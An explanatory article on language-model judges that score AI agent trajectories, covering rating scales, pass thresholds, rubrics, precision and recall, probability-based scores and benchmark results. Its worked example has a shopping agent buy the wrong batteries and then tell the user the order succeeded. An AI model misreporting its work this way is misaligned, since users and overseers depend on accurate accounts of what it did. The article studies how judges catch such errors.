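# Language-Model Judges of Agent Trajectories: Rating Scales, Quality Thresholds and Reliability as Rewards

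## What a trajectory judge does and where its scores are used

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task step by step using tools such as a web browser, a phone or a command line. The record of each attempt is called a trajectory. For web agents, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a sequence that alternates between what was on the screen and the agent's stated reasoning and action, ending with the final state. A trajectory judge is a language model that reads this record and rates how well the attempt went. The rating may be a whole number on a short scale, such as 1 to 5, or a yes or no.

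### One attempt, one rating

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy the cheapest four-pack of rechargeable AA batteries. The attempt goes like this:

1. The agent opens the shop's home page and searches for "rechargeable AA batteries".
2. It sorts the results by price, lowest first.
3. The shop's search is loose, so the top result is a $5 pack of ordinary alkaline batteries. The cheapest rechargeable pack costs $11 and sits two rows down. The agent writes that the first result is the cheapest rechargeable pack, and clicks on it.
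4. The product page opens with "alkaline" in the title. The agent adds the pack to the cart.
5. It goes to the checkout and fills in the delivery address.
6. It places the order and tells the user that the rechargeable batteries are on their way.

The judge receives the request, the six steps and a written rubric that defines each rating. The rubric might define 1 as no useful progress, 2 as a little progress, 3 as an attempt that gets most of the way but misses an important requirement, 4 as a finished task with minor flaws, and 5 as a task done in full. Under this rubric, a judge that compares the title in step 4 with the request should give a 3, or perhaps a 2, because the agent searched and paid without problems but bought the wrong batteries. If the threshold (the lowest rating that counts as a pass) is 4, the attempt fails with either rating.

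A judge that relies on the agent's cheerful closing message may well give a 5 and pass the bad attempt. Lù and colleagues describe a real case of this, in which an agent was told to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. It found the right cereal, put it in the cart and stopped. The judge, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, concluded that the agent had bought it. The scale and cutoff in the example come from NNetNav, a system that generates training data for web agents. Its judge rates attempts from 1 to 5 and passes those that score 4 or higher.

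### Why use a model for this

A program could do the judging instead. For the battery task, it could look up the order in the shop's database and compare the product number with the right one. Such a check is easy to write for one task, but someone has to write checks for every task. *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on desktop computers, needed 134 different evaluation scripts, and its developers spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks. Some requirements are also hard to put into code at all. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants the least expensive opaque phone case. People can recognize an opaque case by looking at it, but it's hard to write a rule for "opaque enough".

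Programs that check an agent's work also make mistakes. *Veritas* (2026) audits the official checkers of several agent benchmarks. In one benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, the checkers for 27 of 82 tasks accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. One of these checkers tests a statistical analysis by searching the code for five text patterns, and a single line that never runs is enough to pass. Checkers also often reject valid solutions that the programmer didn't foresee. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures and found that 10.7% were successes the checker had missed.

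Language models can now write the checkers themselves, which removes much of the cost but does not make the checkers reliable. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write checking programs for 222 agent tasks. Depending on the model, the programs rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. For example, a checker by GPT-6 Astra, the model that came first in the main comparison, failed all nine correct solutions because its list of permitted operations left out a harmless look-up that the task allowed.

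That leaves human judges, who are slow. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators labelled every step of agents' work on 305 computer tasks, which took 5 to 20 hours per task and more than 5,000 hours in total. Giving a single verdict per trajectory would have been far quicker, but a training run can produce many thousands of trajectories, and somebody would have to read them all. The most expensive judge in the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, judged the whole set for about $250. It was right about whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for people, but it did much worse at recognising subgoals that were impossible to begin with.

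A judge is appealing because it is cheap to run and works on tasks for which nobody has written a checker. A well-made checker, where one exists, may be more accurate.

### Four uses of the scores

An agent can keep accepted trajectories in a memory bank and look up similar ones when it gets a new task. A developer can fine-tune a model to imitate the accepted trajectories. In reinforcement learning, the judge's score serves as the reward, so training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. A benchmark can report the share of accepted trajectories as the agent's success rate.

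A wrong verdict makes a success rate inaccurate, but in the other three uses it can change what the agent does next. If the judge gives the battery purchase a 5, the purchase may be saved in memory as an example of how to buy rechargeable batteries.

### Counting a judge's mistakes

Measuring how good a judge is requires comparing its verdicts with a ground truth, which can come from experts or from a program that people have reason to trust. For example, a judge might produce the following result on 100 trajectories, of which 40 are good and 60 are bad.

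| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 51 | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Four numbers describe this table:

- Precision is the share of accepted trajectories that are in fact good: 36 of 45, or 80%.
- Recall is the share of good trajectories that the judge accepts: 36 of 40, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of bad trajectories that the judge accepts: 9 of 60, or 15%.
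- The base rate is the share of all trajectories that are good before anyone filters them: 40 of 100, or 40%.

Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse, because both concern bad trajectories that got through. The difference is what one divides by, and it matters a great deal when good trajectories are rare. Give the same judge a weaker agent, with a base rate of 20%. It still accepts 90% of the good trajectories (18 of 20) and 15% of the bad ones (12 of 80). But now 12 of the 30 accepted trajectories are bad, and precision has dropped from 80% to 60% although the judge hasn't changed at all. In general, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

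precision = *r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

If 5% of trajectories were good, this judge's precision would be about 24%, so roughly three out of four trajectories it accepted would be bad.

The judge's errors also distort reported success rates. It accepts 45% of the first agent's trajectories, though only 40% succeed, and 30% of the second agent's, though only 20% succeed. The overestimate is larger for the weaker agent because it produces more failed trajectories that the judge can wrongly accept.

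Whether a judge's wrong acceptances or wrong rejections do more harm depends on how its scores are used. For fine-tuning, Lù and colleagues put precision first, because every bad trajectory the judge accepts goes into the training data, while rejecting a good one only wastes an example. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found wrong rejections more harmful in preliminary work with an agent that tries again whenever the judge rejects its attempt. A wrong rejection made the agent redo a task it had already finished, and the second try nearly always failed, whereas a wrong acceptance only meant that it didn't get another try.

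### Outcome and process

So far, "good" has meant that the user got what they asked for, which is a rating of the outcome. A judge can also rate the process, meaning how well the agent worked along the way, and the two ratings can differ for the same trajectory.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that scores outcome and process separately. The outcome score is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score is the number of points the agent earned on a list of criteria, divided by the points available. An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login wall it has no password for gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. Such disagreements are common. When the judge scored Fara-7B, a small web agent, on about 600 tasks from the WebTailBench benchmark,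 39.6% of the attempts passed on process and only 23.2% on outcome.

An agent can also reach a good result improperly. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a customer-support desk where an agent may refund the right amount without first checking that the customer is eligible. The customer receives the same final message either way. Mohammadi planted single faults in otherwise correct runs and had a 14-billion-parameter model judge them. When the model saw only the request and the final reply, it flagged runs with this kind of hidden fault exactly as often as the correct runs they came from, so it wasn't detecting the faults. When it saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all 200 hidden faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs.

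A perfect score is unlikely outside such a tidy setting. Even there, the step-by-step judge detected only 18% of the cases where the reply to the customer contained an invented promise. A judge can check the process carefully and still miss faults in the result.

Sometimes the trajectory doesn't contain the evidence needed to settle a verdict. For example, the agent may report that it saved a file, but no screenshot shows the folder. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews newer judges that are themselves agents and can open the file, query the database or run the code before giving a verdict. These checks make judging slower and more expensive, and the survey found uneven gains over ordinary judges.

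### Rating and comparison

A rating from 1 to 5 is absolute, meaning that the judge scores one trajectory against the rubric. A judge can also compare two attempts at the same task and pick the better one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe the trade-off in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Absolute ratings may miss small differences between two answers, and they're likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. But the number of possible comparisons grows quickly, from 45 pairs for 10 attempts to 4,950 for 100. Comparisons also depend on the order of presentation. In their test, GPT-4 judged pairs of deliberately similar answers in both orders and gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases.

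A more basic problem with comparison is that the better of two attempts may still have failed the task, for example by buying alkaline batteries. Using a threshold to accept or reject attempts therefore requires an absolute rating, or at least a comparison with something known to be good enough.

### Where the method comes from

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge chatbots' answers to open-ended questions and found that it agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. A year later, Pan and colleagues used models to judge agents that operate websites and phones. In one version, GPT-4V, a model that can read images, looked at the final screenshot and the list of actions. In another, a smaller model described the screenshot in words and GPT-4 judged from the description. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks with a handwritten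 check for each, the first version agreed with the check 80.6% of the time and the second 82.1%. Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned an agent on the steps that a judge approved, which raised the number of iPhone tasks it could do from 8 to 14 out of 52.

The WebArena percentages are less impressive than they look because the agent solved only 15.6% of the tasks when Pan and colleagues ran it. A judge that rejected every trajectory would have agreed with the check about 84% of the time, more often than either of their judges, but it would be useless because its recall would be zero. Giving the same verdict every time scores lower on later test sets. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 phone trajectories. Human annotators marked 52.8% of them as successes, which is also the score a judge would get by accepting everything. Their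 best judge was right on 90.9%.

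## Designing the judge: what it sees, the scale and the rubric

### What the judge reads

The simplest option is to give the judge the whole record, but the record can be very long. Web agents often receive each page as an accessibility tree, a text outline of everything on the page. Lù and colleagues let their agents read up to 40,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per step. At that limit, a 20-step trajectory would come to 800,000 tokens, many of them from menus and footers.

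A judge could instead look only at the final screen. This works when that screen shows the result, for example when a settings page shows the right switch turned on. In the battery task from the previous section, the final screen is an order confirmation. If the confirmation gives only a price and a delivery date, the judge has no evidence that the agent bought alkaline batteries.

Most judges get something in between, like the list of actions and the final screenshot that Pan and colleagues used. More material doesn't always help. When Lù and colleagues gave a GPT-4o mini judge both the final screenshot and the accessibility tree, its precision was slightly lower than with the screenshot alone.

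### Summaries of what changed: the NNetNav judge

*NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is a method for collecting training examples for web agents without human help. A model explores a website without a set task. After every four actions, the same model, with a different prompt, guesses what user instruction might have led to those actions. The judge then rates how well the actions carry out the guessed instruction. If the rating is too low, the system abandons the attempt and starts a new one.

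The judging has four steps:

1. For each action, a model reads the page before, the page after and the action itself, and describes the change in one or two sentences.
2. The judge receives the instruction and the list of descriptions, but not the pages.
3. It writes down its reasoning about what the instruction requires and whether the changes show that the agent did it.
4. It ends with a rating from 1 to 5.

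The paper treats the result as pass or fail. Lù and colleagues rebuilt the judge for their own tests and took the cutoff of 4 from the original implementation.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The reasoning can therefore inform the rating only if it comes first, since any reasoning written afterward can only be a justification for a rating already given.

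This judge isn't shown the agent's own account of its progress, so an overly cheerful closing message can't mislead it directly. But it depends completely on the summaries, which a model writes before the instruction exists, so they may leave out details that turn out to matter. For example, the summary of step 4 of the battery purchase might read "the cart now contains one pack of AA batteries". That is true, but it omits the word "alkaline", which the judge can't find anywhere else. The summaries are also written from text rather than screenshots, so they will probably miss anything visible only in a picture, such as whether a phone case is opaque.

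Another weakness of NNetNav is that the guessed instruction comes from the same summaries that the judge reads. If a summary is wrong, the instruction will tend to be wrong in the same way, and the two will seem to match.

### Staged judging: DigiData

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DigiData*, built a judge for phone agents that also works from summaries but loses less information. In the first stage, a model receives the user's goal and the screenshots before and after an action, with a green circle where the agent tapped or an arrow where it swiped. It describes the screen before, the screen after and the change, in no more than 100 words each, and includes only details relevant to the goal. In the second stage, the judge reads all the descriptions along with the first and last screenshots of the trajectory, explains its reasoning and answers yes or no.

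A summarizer given the user's request for rechargeable batteries can identify "alkaline" as a detail worth recording. The judge can also check the last screen directly, but it relies on the summaries for the intermediate steps.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 229 successful and 327 failed trajectories. GPT-4o judged 89% of them correctly, with 87% precision and 86% recall. Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model, was right 82% of the time and had a precision of only 73%. Fine-tuning it on about 9,000 trajectories that people had judged raised its accuracy to 87% and its precision to 88%, but its recall fell from 89% to 79%. These tests compared models, not input formats, so they don't show how much the staging helped or whether a judge that read every screen at once would have done better.

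### Letting the judge inspect the result

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, measured how much it helps a judge to be able to check for itself what the trajectory doesn't show. They collected 516 trajectories from 155 tasks in web search, file and database work, and office software. For all tasks except search, they replayed the agent's actions in a fresh copy of the environment and gave the judge tools to inspect the final state. For the search tasks, the judge could look things up on the web.

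Shi and colleagues report F1, a number that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Tools raised the F1 score of GPT-5 mini from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100, and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. DeepSeek with tools beat the best judge without them, Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75.1. GPT-5 mini with tools scored slightly below Gemini.

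The gains were uneven. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but less than 2 on one set of database tasks. Without tools, it scored only 45 on the PowerPoint tasks. If half of those trajectories were successes, a judge that accepted everything would score about 67, so part of the 31-point gain comes from a very low starting score.

DeepSeek's scores rose as Shi and colleagues allowed it more rounds of inspection, with the largest gains from the first few. Increasing reasoning effort did not always raise scores. GPT-5 mini with tools scored 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high.

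A judge can inspect the outcome only if someone can restore the final state or the facts are still available to look up. Shi and colleagues excluded office tasks whose final state they couldn't reproduce reliably, and search tasks about things that change quickly, such as prices. When an agent places an order on a real website, there is no saved copy of the shop to inspect, so a judge with tools would need access to the user's account to check what the agent bought.

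### How many points on the scale

People often choose a scale of 1 to 5 out of convention. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice makes a difference. Twelve graduate students and six language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Mistral 7B, rated 150 items, 25 from each of six text benchmarks, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100.

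For each scale, Li and colleagues compared the average human score with the average model score using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it drops if one set is consistently higher than the other.

| Benchmark | What the raters scored | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
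| MoralChoice | Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval | Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | Answers that may repeat common falsehoods | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | Chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All items together | | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

Human and model scores agreed most closely on the 0 to 5 scale, both overall and in four of the six benchmarks, but the lead over the 0 to 100 scale was tiny. The average gap between human and model scores was 11.1% of the scale's length on 0 to 5, 11.5% on 0 to 100 and 12.2% on 0 to 10. Agreement varied far more with the kind of task than with the scale.

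The study is also only indirect evidence about trajectory judges, because none of its items was an agent trajectory. The closest items were probably the chatbot answers, and the 0 to 10 scale did best on those. Li and colleagues allowed fractional scores, such as 3.7 on the 0 to 5 scale, so they tested the range of the scale but not whether a judge should be limited to five or six whole numbers.

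Scores don't convert reliably from one scale to another. Li and colleagues measured the agreement between each model's scores on the three scales. It averaged 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for chatbot answers, where Mistral 7B's agreement was just 0.48. A cutoff of 4 out of 5 is therefore not the same as a cutoff of 80 out of 100, and a developer who changes the scale needs to choose the cutoff again.

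Scales with negative numbers look like a bad idea. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares prompts, scales and models on ratings of sentiment and toxicity. For toxicity, 73% of the judge designs with a −3 to 3 scale had an average bias of more than 0.2 points after conversion to a 1 to 7 scale, compared with 20% of those with a 0 to 100 scale. This study, too, is about short texts, not agents.

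### What each rating means

The wording of the rubric probably matters more than the number of points on the scale. NNetNav's rubric for full websites gives a 5 for attempts without errors, a 4 for minor errors "or if the task was more than 70% completed", and a 3 or below for very little progress. It doesn't explain how a 1 differs from a 2 or a 3, and an attempt that got halfway doesn't clearly fit any score.

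The 70% clause would be a problem in the battery task. Only the choice of product was wrong, so a judge could reasonably decide that the agent had completed more than 70% of the task and give it a 4, which is a passing score. Murty and colleagues also wrote a version for MiniWoB++, a set of simple practice pages, in which an attempt with major errors gets a 3 or below. That rule would have caught the mistake, but the version for full websites omits it.

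A threshold of 4 separates attempts rated 3 from those rated 4, so the descriptions of those two ratings need the most care. A rubric could, for instance, rule out a 4 whenever the agent missed something the user explicitly asked for, no matter how much else it did.

The DigiData judge doesn't have this problem because it has no middle ratings. Its prompt is a list of rules for answering yes or no. To get a yes, the agent has to achieve the full goal with every detail right. If it reaches the goal and later undoes it, the answer is no, and its decision to stop doesn't count as evidence that it finished. One surprisingly generous rule counts an attempt as a success if the agent takes all the necessary steps but the item turns out to be unavailable. By contrast, the outcome score of Rosset and colleagues counts getting stuck at a login wall as a failure. Either policy can be sensible, but success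 rates under the two aren't comparable.

### Several dimensions instead of one: AdaRubric

A single rating doesn't show what went wrong, so a rubric can rate several dimensions separately. The right dimensions depend on the task. For example, fluency matters for a chatbot but hardly at all for an agent that repairs code. *ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) has a language model write the rubric from a description of the task.

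**Writing the rubric.** The model identifies what success requires, groups the requirements into five dimensions and gives each a weight. For code repair, the dimensions were issue understanding, repository navigation, code correctness, test coverage and patch minimality. The model describes all five ratings for each dimension, from 1 (broken) through 3 (acceptable) to 5 (exemplary), with examples of behaviour. A program checks that the dimensions don't overlap, that the weights add up to 1 and that every rating has a description. If the rubric fails these checks, the model tries once more. If the second attempt also fails, the system uses a ready-made template. All tasks of the same type share one rubric.

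**Scoring the steps.** The judge rates every step on every dimension from 1 to 5 and gives each rating a confidence between 0 and 1, which is low when the step has little to do with the dimension. A typical trajectory on WebArena, the web benchmark from the previous section, has about eight steps, so scoring it takes about 40 model calls, compared with one for a direct prompt.

**Combining the scores.** Ding offers three ways to turn the step scores into one score per dimension. Suppose four steps get 5, 5, 5 and 1 on some dimension, all with full confidence:

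- A plain average gives 4. The weighted mean, which is the default, also takes confidence into account and gives later steps more weight. With the default setting, the last step counts about 1.65 times as much as the first.
- The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, which gives 3.3. It punishes a single bad step more than an average does.
- The minimum gives 1. Ding recommends it for tasks where safety is critical and one bad step should sink the whole attempt.

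The overall score is the sum of the dimension scores, each multiplied by the weight of its dimension.

The weighted mean has a flaw as printed. For step *k* with score *s*, confidence *c* and position weight *w*, the formula is:

dimension score = Σ (*s*ₖ × *c*ₖ × *w*ₖ) / Σ *w*ₖ

The confidence appears in the numerator but not the denominator, so a step with low confidence lowers the score when it should only count for less. In the battery task, for example, only step 5 concerns the delivery address. The agent fills it in perfectly, so on a dimension for the address that step scores 5 with confidence 1. If the other five steps have confidence 0 and the position weights are left out, the result is 5 / 6, or 0.83, which is below the lowest rating on the scale. Dividing by Σ (*c*ₖ × *w*ₖ) would give the correct answer of 5. An appendix to the paper does divide by the confidences, so the printed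 formula may be a slip, but it isn't clear which version produced the results.

### How well AdaRubric agrees with people

Ding compared the scores with those of three human annotators on 300 pairs of trajectories per benchmark. On WebArena, the correlation with the human ratings was 0.79 for AdaRubric and 0.64 for a direct prompt without a rubric. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement up to a change of scale, and 0 would be no relation.)

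The real improvement is probably smaller. The 0.79 is for a version that filters out trajectories with a low score on any dimension, which kept only 61.5% of the data. Filtering doesn't change any trajectory's score, so the correlation must have risen because the rejected trajectories were dropped or counted differently. If they were dropped, 0.79 and 0.64 were computed on different sets of trajectories. Without the filter, the weighted mean reached a correlation of 0.74, though the unfiltered figure is 0.71 and 0.75 in other tables in the paper.

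AdaRubric also uses far more computation than a direct prompt. Ding tested a baseline that makes as many calls as AdaRubric but scores every step for helpfulness, fluency and safety. It reached 0.68, compared with AdaRubric's 0.74, so the fairest estimate of what the task-specific rubric adds is about 0.06.

Ding also ran an ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what each contributes:

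| Version | Correlation with humans on WebArena |
|---|---|
| Generic rubric | 0.51 |
| Template for the domain | 0.65 |
| Generated rubric, no confidence weighting | 0.72 |
| Generated rubric, no filter | 0.75 |
| Full system | 0.79 |

The largest gain in the table, 0.14, comes from replacing the generic rubric with a template for the domain. Generating the rubrics, which Ding calls the core contribution, adds half that on top. A developer whose agent does only one kind of work may therefore get most of the benefit by writing a good rubric by hand. The generic rubric did worse than the direct prompt with no rubric (0.51 against 0.64), but this doesn't establish that a poor rubric is worse than none, because the baseline that reached 0.68 also used generic criteria.

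Five experts rated how fully each rubric covered what matters for a task, on a scale of 1 to 5. The generated rubrics averaged 4.1, the expert-written ones 4.5 and the generic rubric 1.6. The generated rubrics sometimes missed practical issues that experts thought of, such as how an agent should handle a CAPTCHA.

Ding then read 50 cases in which the system's rating and the human's were more than one point apart. In 32% of them, the system gave too much credit for partial completion on tasks that an agent either finishes or doesn't. Averaging over steps encourages this error, since an agent can do nearly every step well and still order the wrong batteries. In another 28%, the system missed a convention of the website, such as its date format. In 16%, Ding thought the human rating was arguably wrong.

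### Reading out the score

Normally the judge writes a rating, such as "4", and a program records only that digit. But the language model assigns a probability to every possible rating before writing one, and the digit leaves out this information. A judge that gives 4 nearly all of the probability can write the same digit as one that splits it between 3 and 4.

To use this information, one first needs the probability of each valid rating. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) gives the calculation. The model has a raw score *z* for every token it could write next. One takes the raw scores of the valid ratings only and rescales them so that the probabilities add up to 1:

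*p*(*k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*₅))

The expected value is then the sum of each rating times its probability:

expected value = 1 × *p*(1) + 2 × *p*(2) + 3 × *p*(3) + 4 × *p*(4) + 5 × *p*(5)

Here are two trajectories for which 4 is the most likely rating:

| | *p*(1) | *p*(2) | *p*(3) | *p*(4) | *p*(5) | Most likely rating | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
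| Trajectory A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Trajectory B | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.3 |

For A, the sum is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.60 + 2.00 + 0.75 = 3.6. For B, it is 0.30 + 2.00 + 2.00 = 4.3. If the program records the most likely rating, both trajectories get a 4 and pass a threshold of 4. If it records the expected value, B ranks above A, and only B passes. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues more generally that taking the most likely rating reduces the distribution to a single point, while the expected value keeps more of the judge's assessment.

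Ranking matters when a system must pick the best of several attempts. NNetNav can generate three attempts per instruction and keep the one its judge scores highest, breaking ties arbitrarily. Ties are likely with so few possible scores, and using expected values would break most of them less arbitrarily.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applies the method to agent trajectories. In one example, two agents had to speed up a database query without changing its result. Both queries ran faster, but only one trajectory was correct. Over 100 runs with a 5-point scale, the expected value never produced a tie and put the correct trajectory first 69 times. With a 20-point scale, it put the correct trajectory first 77 times. A difference of eight runs on a single pair of trajectories could easily be chance, and even with 20 points the order was wrong in about a quarter of runs. Still, the result suggests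 that a long scale might suit a judge whose probabilities can be read, even if a short one is better for a judge that just states a number.

The same idea works for judges that answer yes or no. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" to get a continuous score. For a 1 to 5 judge with a threshold of 4, the closest equivalent is the total probability of a 4 or a 5, which is 65% for trajectory A and 90% for trajectory B.

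The expected value can mislead when the probabilities have two peaks. Suppose a judge can't tell whether an order went through and puts half the probability on 1 and half on 5. The expected value is 3, which suggests a mediocre attempt, although the judge gave that rating no probability. The most likely rating is no better here, since a tiny difference in probability would decide whether it was 1 or 5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that the usual practice of taking the most likely rating assumes a single peak.

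Writing the reasoning first can also reduce the benefit, because the rating probabilities depend on everything the judge has already written. If its reasoning ends with "the agent completed the purchase", nearly all the probability may fall on 5, and the expected value will be almost the same as the stated rating. The readout also cannot recover evidence that the judge never had, such as a word missing from a summary.

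The developer also needs access to the probabilities, which may be limited. *Auditing the Judge* mentions a commercial service that returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. That is normally enough for five ratings, but on a 0 to 100 scale it could cut off part of the distribution.

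## Testing the judge against expert labels

Testing a judge means collecting trajectories, having experts label them, running the judge on the same set and counting its mistakes. Most misleading results come from poorly chosen trajectories, bad labels, or tuning the judge on the same examples used to test it.

### Setting up the test

The trajectories should come from the agents and tasks that the judge will evaluate in use, in their natural proportions. Precision measured on a sample with equal numbers of successes and failures won't hold for an agent that fails nine times out of ten. The sample also has to include trajectories that the judge rejected. Without them, one can measure precision but not recall, because the good trajectories that the judge missed are among the rejected ones.

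Small samples give very rough estimates. Suppose 27 of 100 trajectories are good and the judge accepts 22 of those 27. The measured recall is 81%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 92%. With 295 good trajectories, the interval would extend about four points either way.

Experts should label without seeing the judge's verdict, since it could sway them. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution in *SeekJudge*. They ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a judge on about 1,000 computer-use trajectories that a program had already marked as passed or failed. Codex and the program disagreed on 71. A person checked those 71 without knowing which verdict came from which method, and agreed with Codex on 48.

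A second expert should independently label at least part of the sample, to show how much disagreement is normal. On another set of 278 trajectories, which Wan and colleagues selected for difficulty, an outside expert working blind matched the final labels 80.9% of the time. A judge that scores 80% on such a set does about as well as that expert.

Labels can also be wrong for technical reasons. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that imported decisions from contract reviewers by searching for a particular piece of text. When the text was missing, the program recorded "no violation", even if the reviewer's comment described one. As a result, an agent lost points for correctly flagging missing tax clauses. It is worth reading a few dozen disagreements by hand before concluding that the judge is wrong.

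Finally, developers should hold out some of the labelled trajectories until the judge is finished. They tend to rewrite a prompt after seeing its mistakes, and the rewritten prompt will then do better on those trajectories than on new ones. The split should be by task, so that attempts at the same task don't end up on both sides. Lù and colleagues divided their 351 tasks this way, with 51 for development and 300 for the test.

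### A judge that did well only on its tuning set

Wahi shows how large the difference can be for a judge that rated the quality of software code from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 code directories, the judge gave exactly the reference score on 80% of them. With the same prompt, it matched only 51.9% of the full set of 54 directories, which includes those 15. This judge didn't rate trajectories, but the problem is the same for judges that do.

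The gap is even wider between the original 15 directories and the other 39. The judge matched the expert labels on 12 of the original 15 (80%) and 28 of all 54 (51.9%). If it still got the original 12 right, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Fifteen examples are also too few for a reliable estimate. Even without tuning, 12 matches out of 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 93%.

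Part of the drop may come from the labels. Senior engineers scored only the 15 tuning directories, and the other 39 got their labels from a model that Wahi had tuned to within 0.3 points of the engineers' average scores. Exact agreement on a five-point scale is also a strict test. The average error over all 54 directories was 0.57 points, so a typical miss was about one point. But if the threshold is 4, a one-point miss between 3 and 4 reverses the judge's verdict.

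### Agreement beyond chance

Precision and recall describe the two kinds of mistake. Many studies also report a single figure for agreement, usually Cohen's kappa. Raw agreement can look impressive when most trajectories fail, as it did for Pan and colleagues' judges on WebArena. Kappa subtracts the agreement one would expect if each rater handed out the same share of passes at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

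Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the first section's example of 100 trajectories, the judge and the experts agreed on 87. The judge accepted 45% and the experts 40%, so by chance both would accept 0.45 × 0.40 = 18% of the time and both would reject 0.55 × 0.60 = 33% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 51%, and kappa is (0.87 − 0.51) / 0.49 = 0.73.

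Kappa also depends on the base rate. If the same judge, still with 90% recall and a 15% false-positive rate, is tested on a set where only 5% of trajectories are good, its raw agreement is still 85% but its kappa falls to 0.33. So one shouldn't rank two judges by kappas from different benchmarks.

### AgentRewardBench

The most detailed public test of trajectory judges is AgentRewardBench, by Lù and colleagues. They built agents on four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL) and collected 1,302 trajectories on tasks from five benchmarks. WebArena and VisualWebArena use private copies of shops, forums and similar sites, and VisualWebArena adds tasks that require looking at images. AssistantBench uses real websites. WorkArena contains basic office tasks in the business software ServiceNow, and WorkArena++ contains harder ones.

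Six experts who research web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and stated reasoning. For each trajectory, they recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating the same actions. They discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

A second annotator labelled the GPT-4o agent's roughly 100 WebArena trajectories and agreed with the first annotator about success on 89.3% of them. About 42% of the trajectories were successful, so chance agreement would be about 51% and kappa roughly 0.78. This is good agreement, but it covers only one agent on one benchmark.

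The study tested 12 judges. Three are rebuilt versions of earlier judges: the NNetNav judge and two versions of the judge by Pan and colleagues. The other nine are variants of a simpler judge that receives the request, the actions, the agent's reasoning and either the final screenshot or the final accessibility tree. The table also includes the benchmarks' own checking programs.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
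|---|---|---|---|
| *Official checking programs* | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67.1 |
| GPT-4o, tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 75.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 72.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tree | 68.8% | 81.6% | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o, screenshot | 68.1% | 80.3% | 73.7 |
| Pan and colleagues, described screenshot | 67.7% | 71.9% | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3, tree | 67.7% | 79.0% | 72.9 |
| Pan and colleagues, screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% | 69.5 |
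| GPT-4o mini, screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, screenshot | 64.5% | 86.1% | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, tree | 64.3% | 89.8% | 75.0 |
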